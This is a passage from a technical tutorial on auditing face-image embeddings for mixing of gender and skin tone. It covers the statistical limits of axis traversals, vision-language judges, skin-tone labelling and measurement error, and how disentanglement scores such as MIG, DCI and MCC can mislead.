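The researcher can solve this problem by picking the axis using half the photographs and printing faces from the other half. A meaningless axis then has only a 1 in 512 chance of separating five faces at each end again.

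The choice of examples can also make a method look better than it is. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), a paper on images synthesised to show what a unit responds to, discusses an earlier experiment in which people had to predict which of two photographs activated a unit more strongly. It points out that one photograph had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one, so the pair was not random. Traversals involve even more choices. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, note that a reliable comparison of methods would require traversals from many starting images, for models trained from different random starts and at different points in training.

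### What the ends of an axis leave out

The faces at the two ends of an axis can look cleanly sorted even when the axis separates most of the collection poorly. Suppose that women's values on an axis have a mean of 0.5 and men's a mean of −0.5, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Labelling every face above zero a woman and every face below zero a man would then be right for only 69% of faces. But in a collection of 10,000 faces, half of them women, about 97% of the ten highest faces would be women and the same share of the ten lowest would be men, so a plot of these 20 faces would contain, on average, about half a misplaced face.

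*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a related experiment that used a measure of image similarity, instead of a person, to predict which images activate a unit more. Accuracy fell as the researchers made the task harder by restricting the images to the middle of the activation range, for example between the 45th and 55th percentiles.

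The opposite problem arises with weak mixing, which may be invisible even at the ends. Suppose that a gender axis has a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone. If both follow a bell curve, the average of the top tenth of faces is 1.755 standard deviations above the mean on the axis, and the average of the bottom tenth is the same distance below. The two groups are 3.51 standard deviations apart on the axis, so their average skin tones differ by

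0.1 × 3.51 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations.

If a plot shows ten faces drawn at random from each tenth, the difference between their average skin tones has a standard error (its typical variation by chance) of √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.45. This is larger than the expected difference, so in about one plot in five the observed difference would have the wrong sign. Showing the ten most extreme faces at each end of a collection of 10,000 would raise the expected difference to 0.67, which is still only 1.5 standard errors.

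A researcher would need to measure the skin tone of about 130 faces from each tenth to have an 80% chance of detecting the link at the 5% significance level. Judging by eye would take more faces. Even if a viewer compared skin tones perfectly, the darker of two randomly chosen faces would be further along the axis only 53% of the time, so the viewer would need about 1,000 pairs to distinguish this from chance.

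A computer can detect correlations that are too weak to see in an image plot. With 10,000 labelled faces, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.01, so a correlation of 0.1 is about ten standard errors from zero. Correlations this weak can matter because many of them may add up, as they do in embeddings of chest X-rays.

### Mistaking an unclear picture for missing information

When a plot shows no pattern for an attribute, researchers sometimes take this as evidence that the embedding doesn't contain it. In *AI, Entrepreneurs, and Privacy*, Obschonka, Fisch and colleagues (2024) trained a network to tell which of two faces belonged to an entrepreneur, which it did with 79.5% accuracy. To check for gender bias, they randomly selected 250 men and 60 women, half of each group entrepreneurs, and used PCA to reduce the 512 numbers for each face to two. In the plot, entrepreneurs and non-entrepreneurs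 each formed a cluster, with men and women mixed in both. The researchers concluded that the network had found features of entrepreneurs regardless of gender, and that the embedding did not seem biased towards either gender.

The plot cannot support that conclusion, because PCA keeps the two directions along which the faces vary most and discards the other 510. If an embedding had two directions of variance 100 that were unrelated to gender, and a third of variance 1 that was exactly g, a two-dimensional PCA plot would show men and women completely mixed, while a classifier with access to the third direction could predict gender without error. Offert (2017) argues in *"I know it when I see it"* that reducing an embedding to two or three dimensions already interprets it, before the viewer looks at the plot.

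Even on the two directions in the plot, 310 faces are too few to rule out a moderate difference between women and men. With 60 women and 250 men, the standard error of the difference between their average positions is about 0.14 standard deviations, so a numerical test would often miss a shift smaller than 0.3 standard deviations. The plot does suggest that gender is not one of the main ways these faces differ in the embedding.

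The training design also leaves open whether the embedding separates gender. Both faces in each pair had the same gender, so gender could not help the network choose between them. But the network started from the features of a face recognition model, and nothing in the training penalised it for keeping gender information. Obschonka and colleagues report accuracies of 78.5% for men and 83.1% for women. These figures are useful evidence about errors, but a network can be equally accurate for both genders and still have an embedding that reveals gender.

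### How well viewers do when tested

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people can tell a disentangled embedding from an entangled one. They used two synthetic datasets, one of pictures of simple shapes that varied in properties such as size and rotation, and one of curves made by adding a line to a wave. Each dataset had five known attributes. For each, they compared a generator with one axis per attribute to an autoencoder (similar to a VAE but without the penalty on its embedding) whose axes were heavily entangled.

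In one task, viewers saw generated examples with low, medium and high values on a single axis and had to decide which group a new example belonged to. With the shapes, they were right 75% of the time for the disentangled model and 61% for the entangled one. With the curves, they were right 65% of the time for the disentangled model and 81% for the entangled one. A version of the task that used traversals also did not clearly distinguish the models. Only 15 people took each version, and the researchers set a very strict threshold for significance because they ran 435 tests, so they could have missed a real difference. But viewers were almost equally confident with every model, which suggests that feeling you understand an axis is weak evidence that you do.

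Interviews helped explain the strange result for the curves. Viewers matched the new example to whichever group looked most similar, without working out what the axis meant. This was easy with some of the entangled model's groups because they were so uniform, but hard on some of the disentangled model's axes because their ends looked alike, just as a shape rotated by almost 360 degrees looks like one that has barely rotated.

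In another task, people turned one image into another using a slider for every axis. They completed 75% of the attempts with the disentangled model of the shapes and 15% with the entangled one. For the curves, the figures were 83% and 34%. The difference between the models was large when people could move all the axes together, although it had been unclear when they studied one axis at a time. Like a traversal, this method needs a decoder. It also tests the embedding as a whole, so a good result would not show that any particular axis was free of information about skin colour.

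People also miss more when they have more to check. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave people a list of concepts to look for in a photograph. They recognised 72% of the concepts present when the list had eight items, and 57% when it had 32. Someone who checks a row of faces for gender, skin colour, age, expression, hair and lighting at once will probably miss some of the changes.

Still, pictures can be good evidence that a model has failed, and Kim and Mnih consider traversals useful for this purpose. In their example, a β-VAE trained on simple shapes scored 100% on the measure that Higgins and colleagues had designed, but traversals showed that its axes captured only horizontal position, vertical position and size, and that none changed the shape's orientation. Kim and Mnih also point out that the disentanglement scores of the time could not be used when nobody knew the true attributes of the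 images, so inspecting traversals was the only workable option.

### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can check far more plots than people can. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) proposes using them to label videos and to judge whether a model has separated the attributes. One of the paper's procedures swaps some coordinates between two examples, decodes the results and has a judge, which can be a vision-language model, identify which attribute changed. Repeating this test many times and counting the answers is more informative than asking whether one row looks coherent.

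Other uses of these judges still have the weaknesses of axis plots. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for splitting units that respond to several concepts into units that respond to one. It gave three vision-language models pairs of grids, each showing the nine images with the highest values on a unit, and asked which grid was more coherent. It sampled the units instead of choosing them by hand, and presented each pair twice with the sides swapped. However, the grids show only the images with extreme values. None of the 12 methods compared was a set of random directions, so we can't tell from the results how coherent a random direction would have looked.

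Bağcı and colleagues added a measure that covers each unit's whole range of values. They chose the single concept that best explained a unit's values, then tested on new images how closely the concept's presence correlated with those values. For units from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, the methods ranked quite differently on the two measures. The method that the judges ranked first came seventh on the new measure, with an average correlation of 0.26. The best method averaged 0.34, and DINOv2's original axes averaged 0.10. The nine images at the top of an axis can therefore look similar even when the concept predicts very little about the rest of the axis.

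Vision-language models may also report differences where people see none. In an experiment in *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three models judged which of two generated images expressed a value more strongly, for 60 pairs. Most people answered "about the same" for 30 pairs, but most of the models did so for only 5. The models agreed with one another 74% of the time and people 54%, so agreement among several models does not make up for a bias they share. A model that rarely answers "about the same" will probably report a trend in a row of faces that has none.

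Vision-language models can also miss real differences. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the internal workings of image generators, compared one such model with human annotators. In most of the experiments with three annotators, the model agreed with each person about as often as the people agreed with one another. But when the model's labels replaced one annotator's in an experiment on colour, an effect of 7.9 percentage points shrank to 2.5 and was no longer significant. *ImagenWorld* (2026) reports that a model's ratings of generated images tracked people's well on broad qualities such as relevance to the prompt, but were too lenient about visual defects such as unreadable text. Neither experiment involved the skin tone of real faces, but both suggest that good overall agreement with people is not enough to show that a model can detect a slight drift in colour.

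### A protocol for viewing an axis

The following protocol tests a claim such as "axis 7 tracks gender and does not carry skin colour". It requires face images labelled for gender presentation and skin tone.

1. Before looking at any faces, write down the axis, the number of faces to print and the result that would count against the claim. If the axis is not known in advance, search for it in one half of the collection and make all the plots from the other half.

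2. Make separate rows for women and for men. Within each group, divide the faces into tenths by their value on the axis and draw ten faces at random from each tenth. The tenths must come from each group separately, because a good gender axis leaves few men in the upper tenths of the whole collection. Since gender does not vary within a row, a drift in skin tone is easier to see.

3. Make separate rows for people with light and dark skin in the same way, and check that each goes from masculine to feminine presentation. If only one does, the axis does not track gender for everyone. Alongside the rows, report the correlation between the axis and skin tone for all the women and all the men in the collection. A row of 100 faces is too short to reveal a correlation of 0.1, because the standard error is also about 0.1.

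4. Make the same rows for 19 random directions. To create one, put all the axes on a common scale and draw a weight for each from a bell curve with mean zero. If axis 7 were no better than a random direction, it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of showing the clearest gender trend of the 20. The random directions also show how much drift in skin tone to expect from an arbitrary direction in this embedding. Add some rows in shuffled order to find out how often raters report a trend that isn't there.

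5. Give the rows, without captions and in random order, to several raters who don't know the claim. Ask them first to describe what changes, if anything, and then to look for one or two named attributes, with "no change" as a possible answer. Next, show them pairs of new faces, including some from the middle of the axis, and ask which face belongs further along. Judge the raters by their accuracy on these pairs and disregard how confident they feel. A vision-language model used as a rater should see the same random and shuffled rows.

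6. Repeat the whole test with faces from a second source, keeping the axis and the direction of its scale fixed. If the trend in gender disappears or a drift in skin tone appears, the original result depended on the first collection of photographs.

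## Labelling gender and skin colour and choosing the test faces

The protocol for viewing an axis and most of the stronger tests need faces labelled for gender presentation and skin tone. Errors in these labels, or too few faces of some kinds in the test set, can hide the mixing that a test is meant to detect.

### What a photograph can show

People can judge from a photograph how masculine or feminine someone appears and how light or dark their skin looks in that picture, but not their gender identity or ancestry. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) therefore treats CelebA's "Male" tag as a perceived category. Annotators assigned the tag based on the subjects' appearance, and there is little documentation of who the annotators were or how they handled ambiguous faces. The tag can support a claim that an axis tracks perceived gender presentation, but it cannot show how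 a model treats non-binary people because it has only two values.

The alternative is to ask the people in the photographs to describe themselves. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, present FHIBE, a collection of 10,318 images of 1,981 people who reported their own pronouns and ancestry. They warn that guessing race or gender from images can entrench stereotypes and harm people when the guess is wrong. Sony AI's *data card* for the collection lists natural skin tone as self-reported too.

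Whether to use perceived or self-reported labels depends on the claim being tested. Perceived labels are better for testing what an axis responds to, because the model receives only pixels. Self-reported labels are better for testing whether a product works equally well for women and men. Generated faces can't have self-reported labels. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) state that their gender and race terms refer only to how the subjects appear.

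### Scales for skin colour

The Fitzpatrick scale sorts people into six types by how their skin reacts to sunlight, from "always burns" to "never burns". Dermatologists first used it to choose doses of ultraviolet treatment for white patients, and the two darkest types were added later. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) compared 345 people's self-reported types with readings from a colormeter, a handheld device that measures skin under its own light. Fitzpatrick type explained 48% of the variance in skin lightness, less than the 72% explained by whether a person identified as Black or White. Labelling Fitzpatrick types from photographs is also a problem because a photograph does not show how someone burns or tans.

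The Monk scale has ten tones, which raters match to a face by eye. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues chose it in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) because it covers a broader range of skin than Fitzpatrick without overwhelming raters with options. Its numbers are ranks, not exact colours. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024), Cook, Howard and colleagues found that its swatches, especially the lighter ones, did not match the measured skin colour of the people who chose them.

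A computer can also calculate skin tone from the pixels. The usual measure is the individual typology angle (ITA), which uses a standard colour space with three coordinates: L\* runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, a\* from green to red, and b\* from blue to yellow. The formula is

ITA = arctan((L\* − 50)/b\*) · 180/π.

If a patch of skin has L\* = 65 and b\* = 18, the fraction is 15/18 ≈ 0.83 and the ITA is about 40°. Higher angles mean lighter skin. *TrustSkin* (2025) counts angles above 55° as light and angles below 30° as dark, so this patch is medium. Other researchers divide light from dark at 28°, and *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) reports no consensus on the thresholds. An auditor can avoid choosing thresholds by using the angle itself.

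ITA leaves out a\*, so two faces that differ only in redness get the same value. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, propose measuring two dimensions instead: L\* for tone, and the hue angle

h\* = arctan(b\*/a\*) · 180/π.

With a\* = 14, the patch above has a hue of about 52°. Thong and colleagues count L\* above 60 as light and hue above 55° as yellow, so this patch is light and red. In CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 images derived from CelebA, 47% of faces are light and red and 6% are dark and yellow. An auditor who checks only lightness could miss that a gender axis also encodes hue.

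### How lighting changes the label

If dimmer light lowers the patch's L\* from 65 to 57 and leaves b\* unchanged, the ITA falls from 40° to 21°, which moves the same person from medium to dark in the *TrustSkin* groups.

Real photographs vary much more than this. Howard and colleagues compared pictures of the same people taken in one facility, with different cameras and on different days. The lightness of one person's face varied by about 38 units between pictures on average, while the averages for Black and White participants differed by only 13. The correlation between lightness in these photographs and the colormeter reading was 0.45. It rose to 0.92 when the researchers used a single camera and corrected for a neutral grey background.

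The error can also depend on skin tone. In an experiment with rendered faces, *True to Tone?* (2026) found that changing the lighting made little difference to the ITA error for the two lightest classes. For the darkest class, the median error rose from 11 under one lighting set-up to 54 under another.

If the skin label comes from the same photograph as the embedding, an axis that tracks the photograph's brightness will correlate with the label even if it carries no information about the person's skin. Face recognition networks encode properties of the photograph, such as contrast. An auditor with several photographs of each person can measure skin tone in one and take the embedding from another with different lighting, so that the same lighting error does not affect both.

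Human raters partly correct for lighting. Cook and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to rate the skin colour of eight subjects, each photographed with three cameras. Faces in one camera's pictures were 21.7 units darker than in another's, but the ratings shifted by the equivalent of only 2 to 4 units.

However, the same raters made errors that measuring pixels avoids. They rated subjects who identified as White about two steps lighter, on a ten-step scale, than subjects who identified as Black and had the same measured lightness. Their skin tone labels therefore partly reflect other facial features, and an axis for one of those features could appear to encode skin tone. The raters also rated men less than 0.2 steps lighter than women. This would give even a perfect gender axis a small false correlation with skin tone, which disappears when the auditor analyses women and men separately.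 The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only eight subjects.

### CelebA's "Pale Skin" tag

CelebA, the source of many published traversals, labels skin tone only with a yes-or-no tag, "Pale Skin". Park and He warn that this tag is not a validated measure of skin tone or racial identity. A "no" covers everyone from people with a light tan to people with the darkest skin, so the tag cannot show whether an axis distinguishes among these skin tones.

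CelebA's "Pale Skin" tag is also inconsistent. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 of the images. The two labellers disagreed about pale skin for 237 images and about "Male" for 23. The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA. Their counts imply that 318 pairs have the "Pale Skin" tag on at least one copy, and that 144 of these (45%) have it on only one. The "Male" tag differs in only 12 of the 5,068 pairs.

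Thong and colleagues found that editing faces to look more or less pale, as defined by CelebA's "Pale Skin" label, changed their hue as well as their lightness. A paper's report that its gender axis is uncorrelated with "Pale Skin" is very weak evidence that the axis does not encode skin colour.

### How label error hides mixing

The reliability of a label is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people, with the rest due to error. If the error is random, then

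observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability.

With a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.30 between an axis and skin tone appears as 0.30 × 0.77 ≈ 0.23. Splitting the scale into "light" and "dark" at the middle weakens the correlation further, by a factor of about 0.8 for bell-shaped values, which leaves 0.19.

Label error can make an entangled axis look as if it mainly encodes gender, because gender labels usually contain much less error than skin tone labels. The rotated axis u = (g + s)/√2 correlates at 0.71 with both gender and skin colour. Suppose the gender labels are perfect and the skin tone labels correlate at 0.45 with true skin tone, as in the uncontrolled photographs. The observed correlations will be 0.71 with gender and 0.71 × 0.45 ≈ 0.32 with skin tone. Gender then seems to account for 50% of the axis's variance and skin tone for 10%, although their true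 shares are equal.

Label error can also make an effect appear to come from a different attribute. Howard and colleagues simulated face-matching scores that depended on gender, age and true skin lightness, but not on race. They then used a standard statistical procedure to choose which attributes to include in models of the scores. When lightness was measured with a colormeter, 97% of the models included lightness and 17% included race. When it was taken from uncontrolled photographs, 29% included lightness and almost all included race. Similarly, an axis that tracks skin lightness could appear to track ancestry, or gender if the women in the test set tend to have lighter skin than the men.

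### Measuring agreement between raters

An auditor can estimate reliability by having several people label the same faces, but the common measures of agreement give very different impressions. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo et al., 2026) compared three people's Monk ratings of 1,000 individuals. Raters chose exactly the same tone 38.8% of the time and were within one step 88% of the time. The intraclass correlation, an estimate of reliability, was 0.94.

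That figure is high partly because the sample contained 100 people from each of the ten tones. Evenly spread tones have a variance of 8.25, so a reliability of 0.94 implies an error variance of about 0.54. If raters made equally large errors on a collection whose tones had a standard deviation of one step, reliability would be only 1/1.54 ≈ 0.65. Auditors should therefore calculate reliability on their own test faces, separately for women and men.

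Merging skin-colour categories raises measured agreement. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reports a kappa of 0.24 for six Fitzpatrick types and 0.59 for the same types merged into lighter and darker, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. However, a test that uses the merged labels cannot detect an axis that tracks skin-colour differences within either group.

A better way to reduce random error is to average more ratings. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

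kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

If a single rater's reliability is 0.6, averaging three raters' scores raises it to 0.82 and averaging ten raises it to 0.94. With ten raters, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.29. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings for difficult images, two from each of five regions of the world, because ratings can differ by region. In one case, photographers in India mostly rated a subject between 3 and 5 on the Monk scale, while photographers in the United States mostly rated the same subject between 5 and 7. Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the raters share, such as an effect of the subject's race on their ratings.

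An audit report should give the skin colour scale, the number of raters, where they live, how closely they agreed and the instructions they received. The instructions matter because *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) found that the order of the scale and whether the face was visible significantly affected agreement between raters.

### Choosing the faces

The test set should contain every combination of gender presentation and skin tone, preferably in equal numbers. Equal numbers remove the correlation between gender and skin tone from the test set, so a perfect gender axis will not predict skin tone there. Correlation in the training data may still have shaped the axes.

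A large collection can have very few images for some combinations of attributes. FHIBE has more than 10,000 images, but when Xiang and colleagues divided them by pronouns, age group and skin tone, the median combination had 42 images and the smallest had one. Adding detailed ancestry reduced the median to nine. An audit should report the size of the smallest group and count people instead of photographs, since six pictures of one person are not six independent observations.

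The people in the test set should not appear in the data used to train the model or any classifier used in the test. Matias and colleagues' skin tone classifier had an average accuracy of 90.5% across the ten tones when photographs of the same person could be in both the training and test sets, but 35.6% on people who were not in its training data. It had apparently learned to recognise individuals or their backgrounds, which is a particular risk when testing a face recognition network on celebrities.

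If an auditor has too few faces in some groups, generated faces are a risky substitute. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in generated faces and real photographs to test programs that rate image quality. One program's scores strongly favoured darker skin on the generated faces but favoured lighter skin, much more weakly, on the real ones.

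The number of faces needed depends on the smallest correlation that matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 at the 5% significance level, the approximate number is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84)/0.1)² = 784.

This assumes perfect labels. Dividing by the reliability allows for random error, so a reliability of 0.6 raises the number to about 1,300.

With perfect labels, the protocol needs 784 people of each gender to correlate the axis with skin tone separately for women and men. If they are spread evenly over the ten Monk tones, each cell of one gender and one tone has about 80 people. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 within a single cell, such as between the axis and age among women of one tone, takes 784 people in that cell. Doing this for all 20 cells would take almost 16,000 people. The collection that Matias and colleagues assembled from eight existing collections contains 3,564.

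With fewer faces, a correlation near zero does not show that an axis is unrelated to skin tone. Even with 784 women, an observed correlation of 0.02 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.09. If the skin tone labels have a reliability of 0.6, the upper end corresponds to a true correlation of 0.09/√0.6 ≈ 0.12, which is more than the 0.1 that the auditor set out to detect.

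## Scoring how well axes match attributes

With a balanced set of labelled faces, an auditor can calculate a disentanglement score, a single number for how well the axes match the attributes. Researchers have proposed many such scores, and the same embedding can do well on one and less well on another. For example, *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports averages of 0.975 on one score and 0.837 on another for the same models. Results differ partly because some scores measure whether an axis carries only gender, while others measure whether only one axis carries gender. None measures whether the remaining axes together reveal gender.

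### Holding one attribute fixed

To compute the score that Higgins and colleagues designed for β-VAE, a researcher picks an attribute, such as gender, and draws many pairs of faces that share it while everything else varies. The researcher embeds both faces in each pair, takes the absolute difference between them on each axis and averages it over the pairs. If an axis tracks only gender, its average difference is zero for pairs that share gender. The researcher repeats this for the other attributes, then trains a linear classifier to predict from the averages which attribute the pairs shared. The score is the classifier's accuracy.

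The classifier can succeed even if each axis mixes gender and skin colour. Let g and s again be independent scales with the same variance, and take the axes 0.8g + 0.6s and 0.6g − 0.8s. When two faces share a gender, they differ only in s, so their differences on the two axes are in the ratio 6 to 8. When they share a skin colour, the ratio is 8 to 6. A linear classifier can tell these two cases apart, so the embedding scores 100%, although skin colour accounts for 36% of the variance of the first axis.

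The score can also reach 100% when the embedding is missing an attribute. If none of the average differences is near zero, the classifier can predict that the pairs share the attribute that has no axis. This is how the model that Kim and Mnih described could get a perfect score without an axis for orientation. If the classifier only has to tell gender and skin colour apart, an embedding that contains gender but not skin colour scores 100%.

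Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score to solve this problem. The researcher draws batches of faces that share a value of one attribute, divides each axis by its standard deviation over the whole collection, and finds the axis with the lowest variance in each batch. The researcher then assigns each axis to the attribute for which it most often has the lowest variance. The score is the share of batches for which this rule identifies the shared attribute correctly. An embedding whose only axis is gender now scores 50%, which is chance for two attributes.

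However, the problem returns when there are many axes. Suppose one of 512 axes encodes gender and the other 511 are unrelated to gender or skin colour. In a batch of women, the gender axis has zero variance. In a batch of faces with the same skin tone, the lowest variance falls by chance on one of the other 511 axes almost every time. With enough batches, the rule assigns all 511 to skin colour and identifies the shared attribute correctly nearly 100% of the time.

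The FactorVAE score does not detect the mixture of 0.8g and 0.6s either. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) gives a more extreme example with three attributes and three axes. Every axis is a sum of all three attributes with weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and the FactorVAE score is still 1.

### Comparing the two best axes for an attribute

Most other scores start from a table with a row for each axis and a column for each attribute. In the mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues proposed, each entry is the mutual information between an axis and an attribute, which measures how much knowing the position on the axis reduces uncertainty about the attribute. If half the faces are women's and half are men's, the uncertainty about gender, called its entropy, is 1 bit. An axis that determines gender exactly has 1 bit of mutual information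 with gender, and an unrelated axis has none.

Suppose that half the faces have light skin and half dark, and that an embedding has three axes with the following mutual information in bits:

| Axis | Gender | Skin colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

For each attribute, MIG subtracts the second-highest value in the column from the highest and divides by the entropy of the attribute. With K attributes a₁ to a_K,

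MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(best axis; aₖ) − I(second-best axis; aₖ)] / H(aₖ),

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. The gap is 0.72 − 0.12 = 0.60 for gender and 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.24 for skin colour, so MIG is 0.42.

The gap shrinks if the embedding contains a second copy of an attribute or a rotation spreads the attribute over several axes. In (g, s, g), two axes each have 1 bit about gender, so the gap for gender is zero. On the four two-valued faces, the rotated axes u and v each have half a bit about gender and half a bit about skin colour, so MIG is zero.

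But MIG can be perfect even when one axis mixes both attributes. Suppose the first axis is g + s/2 and every other axis is noise. The four positions on the first axis determine both gender and skin colour, so that axis carries 1 bit of information about each and the others carry none. Both gaps are 1, and so is MIG. A high MIG is therefore evidence that no other single axis carries gender, but not that the gender axis carries no information about skin colour.

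*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) introduces SAP (separated attribute predictability), a score that uses the same gap but replaces mutual information with simpler measures. For a continuous attribute, each entry in the table is the share of the attribute's variance that a linear fit on one axis explains. For gender, it is the accuracy of the best threshold on the axis, with errors on women and men counting equally. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that SAP, too, can be high when one axis captures two attributes.

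SAP can also mislead because it relies on straight-line fits. Sepliarskaia and colleagues tried an embedding in which each axis is the 15th power of a different attribute. The axes separate the attributes perfectly, but SAP is only 0.32. In another test, they took two axes that each matched one attribute and added a third that mixed the 25th powers of both. SAP was 0.98, because a straight line fits the third axis badly. In their analysis of five scores, only MIG was reliably high for embeddings with the property it was supposed to measure and low for those without it.

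The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. In a comparison by Kumar and colleagues on pictures of simple shapes, one of their own models beat a β-VAE on the β-VAE score, by 98.7% to 95.7%, but lost on SAP, by 0.19 to 0.55. Judging by eye, they thought the β-VAE had the cleaner traversals, even though this went against their own model. Results on shapes are also a poor guide to results on faces. On CelebA, none of the six models in their main comparison exceeded 14.8% on the β-VAE score.

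### Measuring how many attributes an axis carries

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three scores, now known together as DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They train a regressor, a model that predicts a number, to predict each attribute from all the axes at once. They then record how important each axis was to each prediction. If Rᵢⱼ is the importance of axis i for attribute j, the share of the axis's importance that goes to that attribute is

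Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ.

The disentanglement of the axis is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ,

where log_K is the logarithm to base K, the number of attributes. It is 1 if the axis is important for only one attribute and 0 if it is equally important for all of them. The overall score is an average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each axis's share of the total importance.

For two attributes, the logarithm has base 2. An axis whose importance is split 90/10 between gender and skin colour has

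D = 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1 − 0.14 − 0.33 = 0.53,

and one with a split of 80/20 has

D = 1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 1 − 0.26 − 0.46 = 0.28.

A score of 0.53 may sound like an axis that is half entangled, when nine-tenths of its importance is for gender.

To continue the example, let the numbers in the table also serve as importances, although in practice they would come from the regressors. Axis 1 has a split of 90/10, and axes 2 and 3 both have splits of 20/80. The three axes have total importances of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, which give weights of 0.47, 0.35 and 0.18. The overall disentanglement is

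0.47 × 0.53 + 0.35 × 0.28 + 0.18 × 0.28 ≈ 0.40.

Completeness measures whether one axis holds all the importance for an attribute. It uses the same calculation, but on the columns and with the number of axes as the base of the logarithm. Here it is 0.43 for gender and 0.18 for skin colour. Informativeness is the regressors' prediction error, so lower values are better.

Modularity, the score in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, also measures whether an axis carries only one attribute, but uses mutual information. With two attributes, it divides the smaller value in each row by the larger, squares the result and subtracts it from 1. Axis 1 scores 1 − (0.08/0.72)² ≈ 0.99 and the other two score 0.94 each, for an average of 0.95. The same table has a DCI disentanglement of 0.40. Modularity is higher because squaring makes small amounts of mixing almost disappear.

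Both scores also depend on how many attributes the researcher lists. An axis that is equally important for gender and skin colour, and has equal mutual information about each, scores 0 on both measures if those are the only attributes listed. If the researcher adds eight attributes unrelated to the axis, its DCI disentanglement rises to 0.70 and its modularity to 0.89. An axis can therefore score high on a long list even if it completely mixes the two sensitive attributes. A long list can also lower the score of an axis that mainly captures one attribute. In an example by Sepliarskaia and colleagues, an axis has 80% of its importance for one attribute and 2% for each of ten others, and its DCI disentanglement is only 0.60.

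The choice of regressor also affects the scores and can change which model ranks higher. On pictures of a teapot that varied in angle and colour, Eastwood and Williams used a lasso (a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero) and a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees). With the lasso, a β-VAE scored 0.66 for disentanglement and an ordinary VAE scored 0.67. With the forest, they scored 0.90 and 0.86 respectively.

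### Correlation and explained variance

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) assigns a different axis to each attribute, choosing the assignment that makes the average correlation as high as possible:

MCC = (1/K) max Σₖ |corr(aₖ, axis assigned to aₖ)|.

The rotated axes u and v are each half gender and half skin colour. Every correlation has an absolute value of 0.71, so MCC is 0.71, which a reader could easily mistake for a fairly good result.

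R² is the share of an attribute's variance that a regression on the whole embedding explains, averaged over attributes. It measures whether the embedding contains information about the attributes, but not which axes hold it. R² is 1 for both (g, s) and (u, v). It is useful alongside the other scores because axes cannot separate attributes that the embedding does not encode.

The table matches the scores to the claims that someone might make about a gender axis.

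| Claim | Scores that test it |
|---|---|
| The axis predicts gender | The axis's own correlation with gender, which MCC averages with others |
| The axis carries no other attribute | DCI disentanglement, modularity and, loosely, the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores |
| No other single axis carries gender | MIG, SAP, DCI completeness |
| The remaining coordinates jointly reveal no gender | None |
| Changing gender in an image moves only this axis | None |

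### Tests on embeddings with known answers

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on embeddings they calculated by formula from invented attributes. They therefore knew exactly how each axis depended on the attributes and could rule out poor training as the cause of a wrong score. Most of the embeddings had five attributes and 1,000 samples. No score passed all four tests, which checked whether a score stayed the same when the attributes became correlated, fell when an attribute was missing, stayed the same when there were surplus axes, and was near zero when the axes were random numbers.

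**Correlated attributes.** MCC rose as high as 0.97 for embeddings that mixed the attributes. The reason is that when two attributes are strongly correlated, a mixture of them closely resembles each one. Take the axes g + s/2 and s + g/2, and let ρ be the correlation between g and s. The formula that Joshi and colleagues derived then gives

MCC = (1 + ρ/2) / √(1.25 + ρ).

MCC is 0.89 when the attributes are uncorrelated and 0.98 when ρ is 0.8, although the axes mix the attributes in the same way in both cases. Correlation between the attributes can also lower the score. For u and v, MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.63 over the same range, because v is the difference between two attributes that are becoming more correlated.

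DCI disentanglement fell close to zero for even moderately mixed embeddings, which made them hard to distinguish from embeddings with no information. For a perfectly separated embedding, MIG fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation rose to 0.99, while R² stayed steady.

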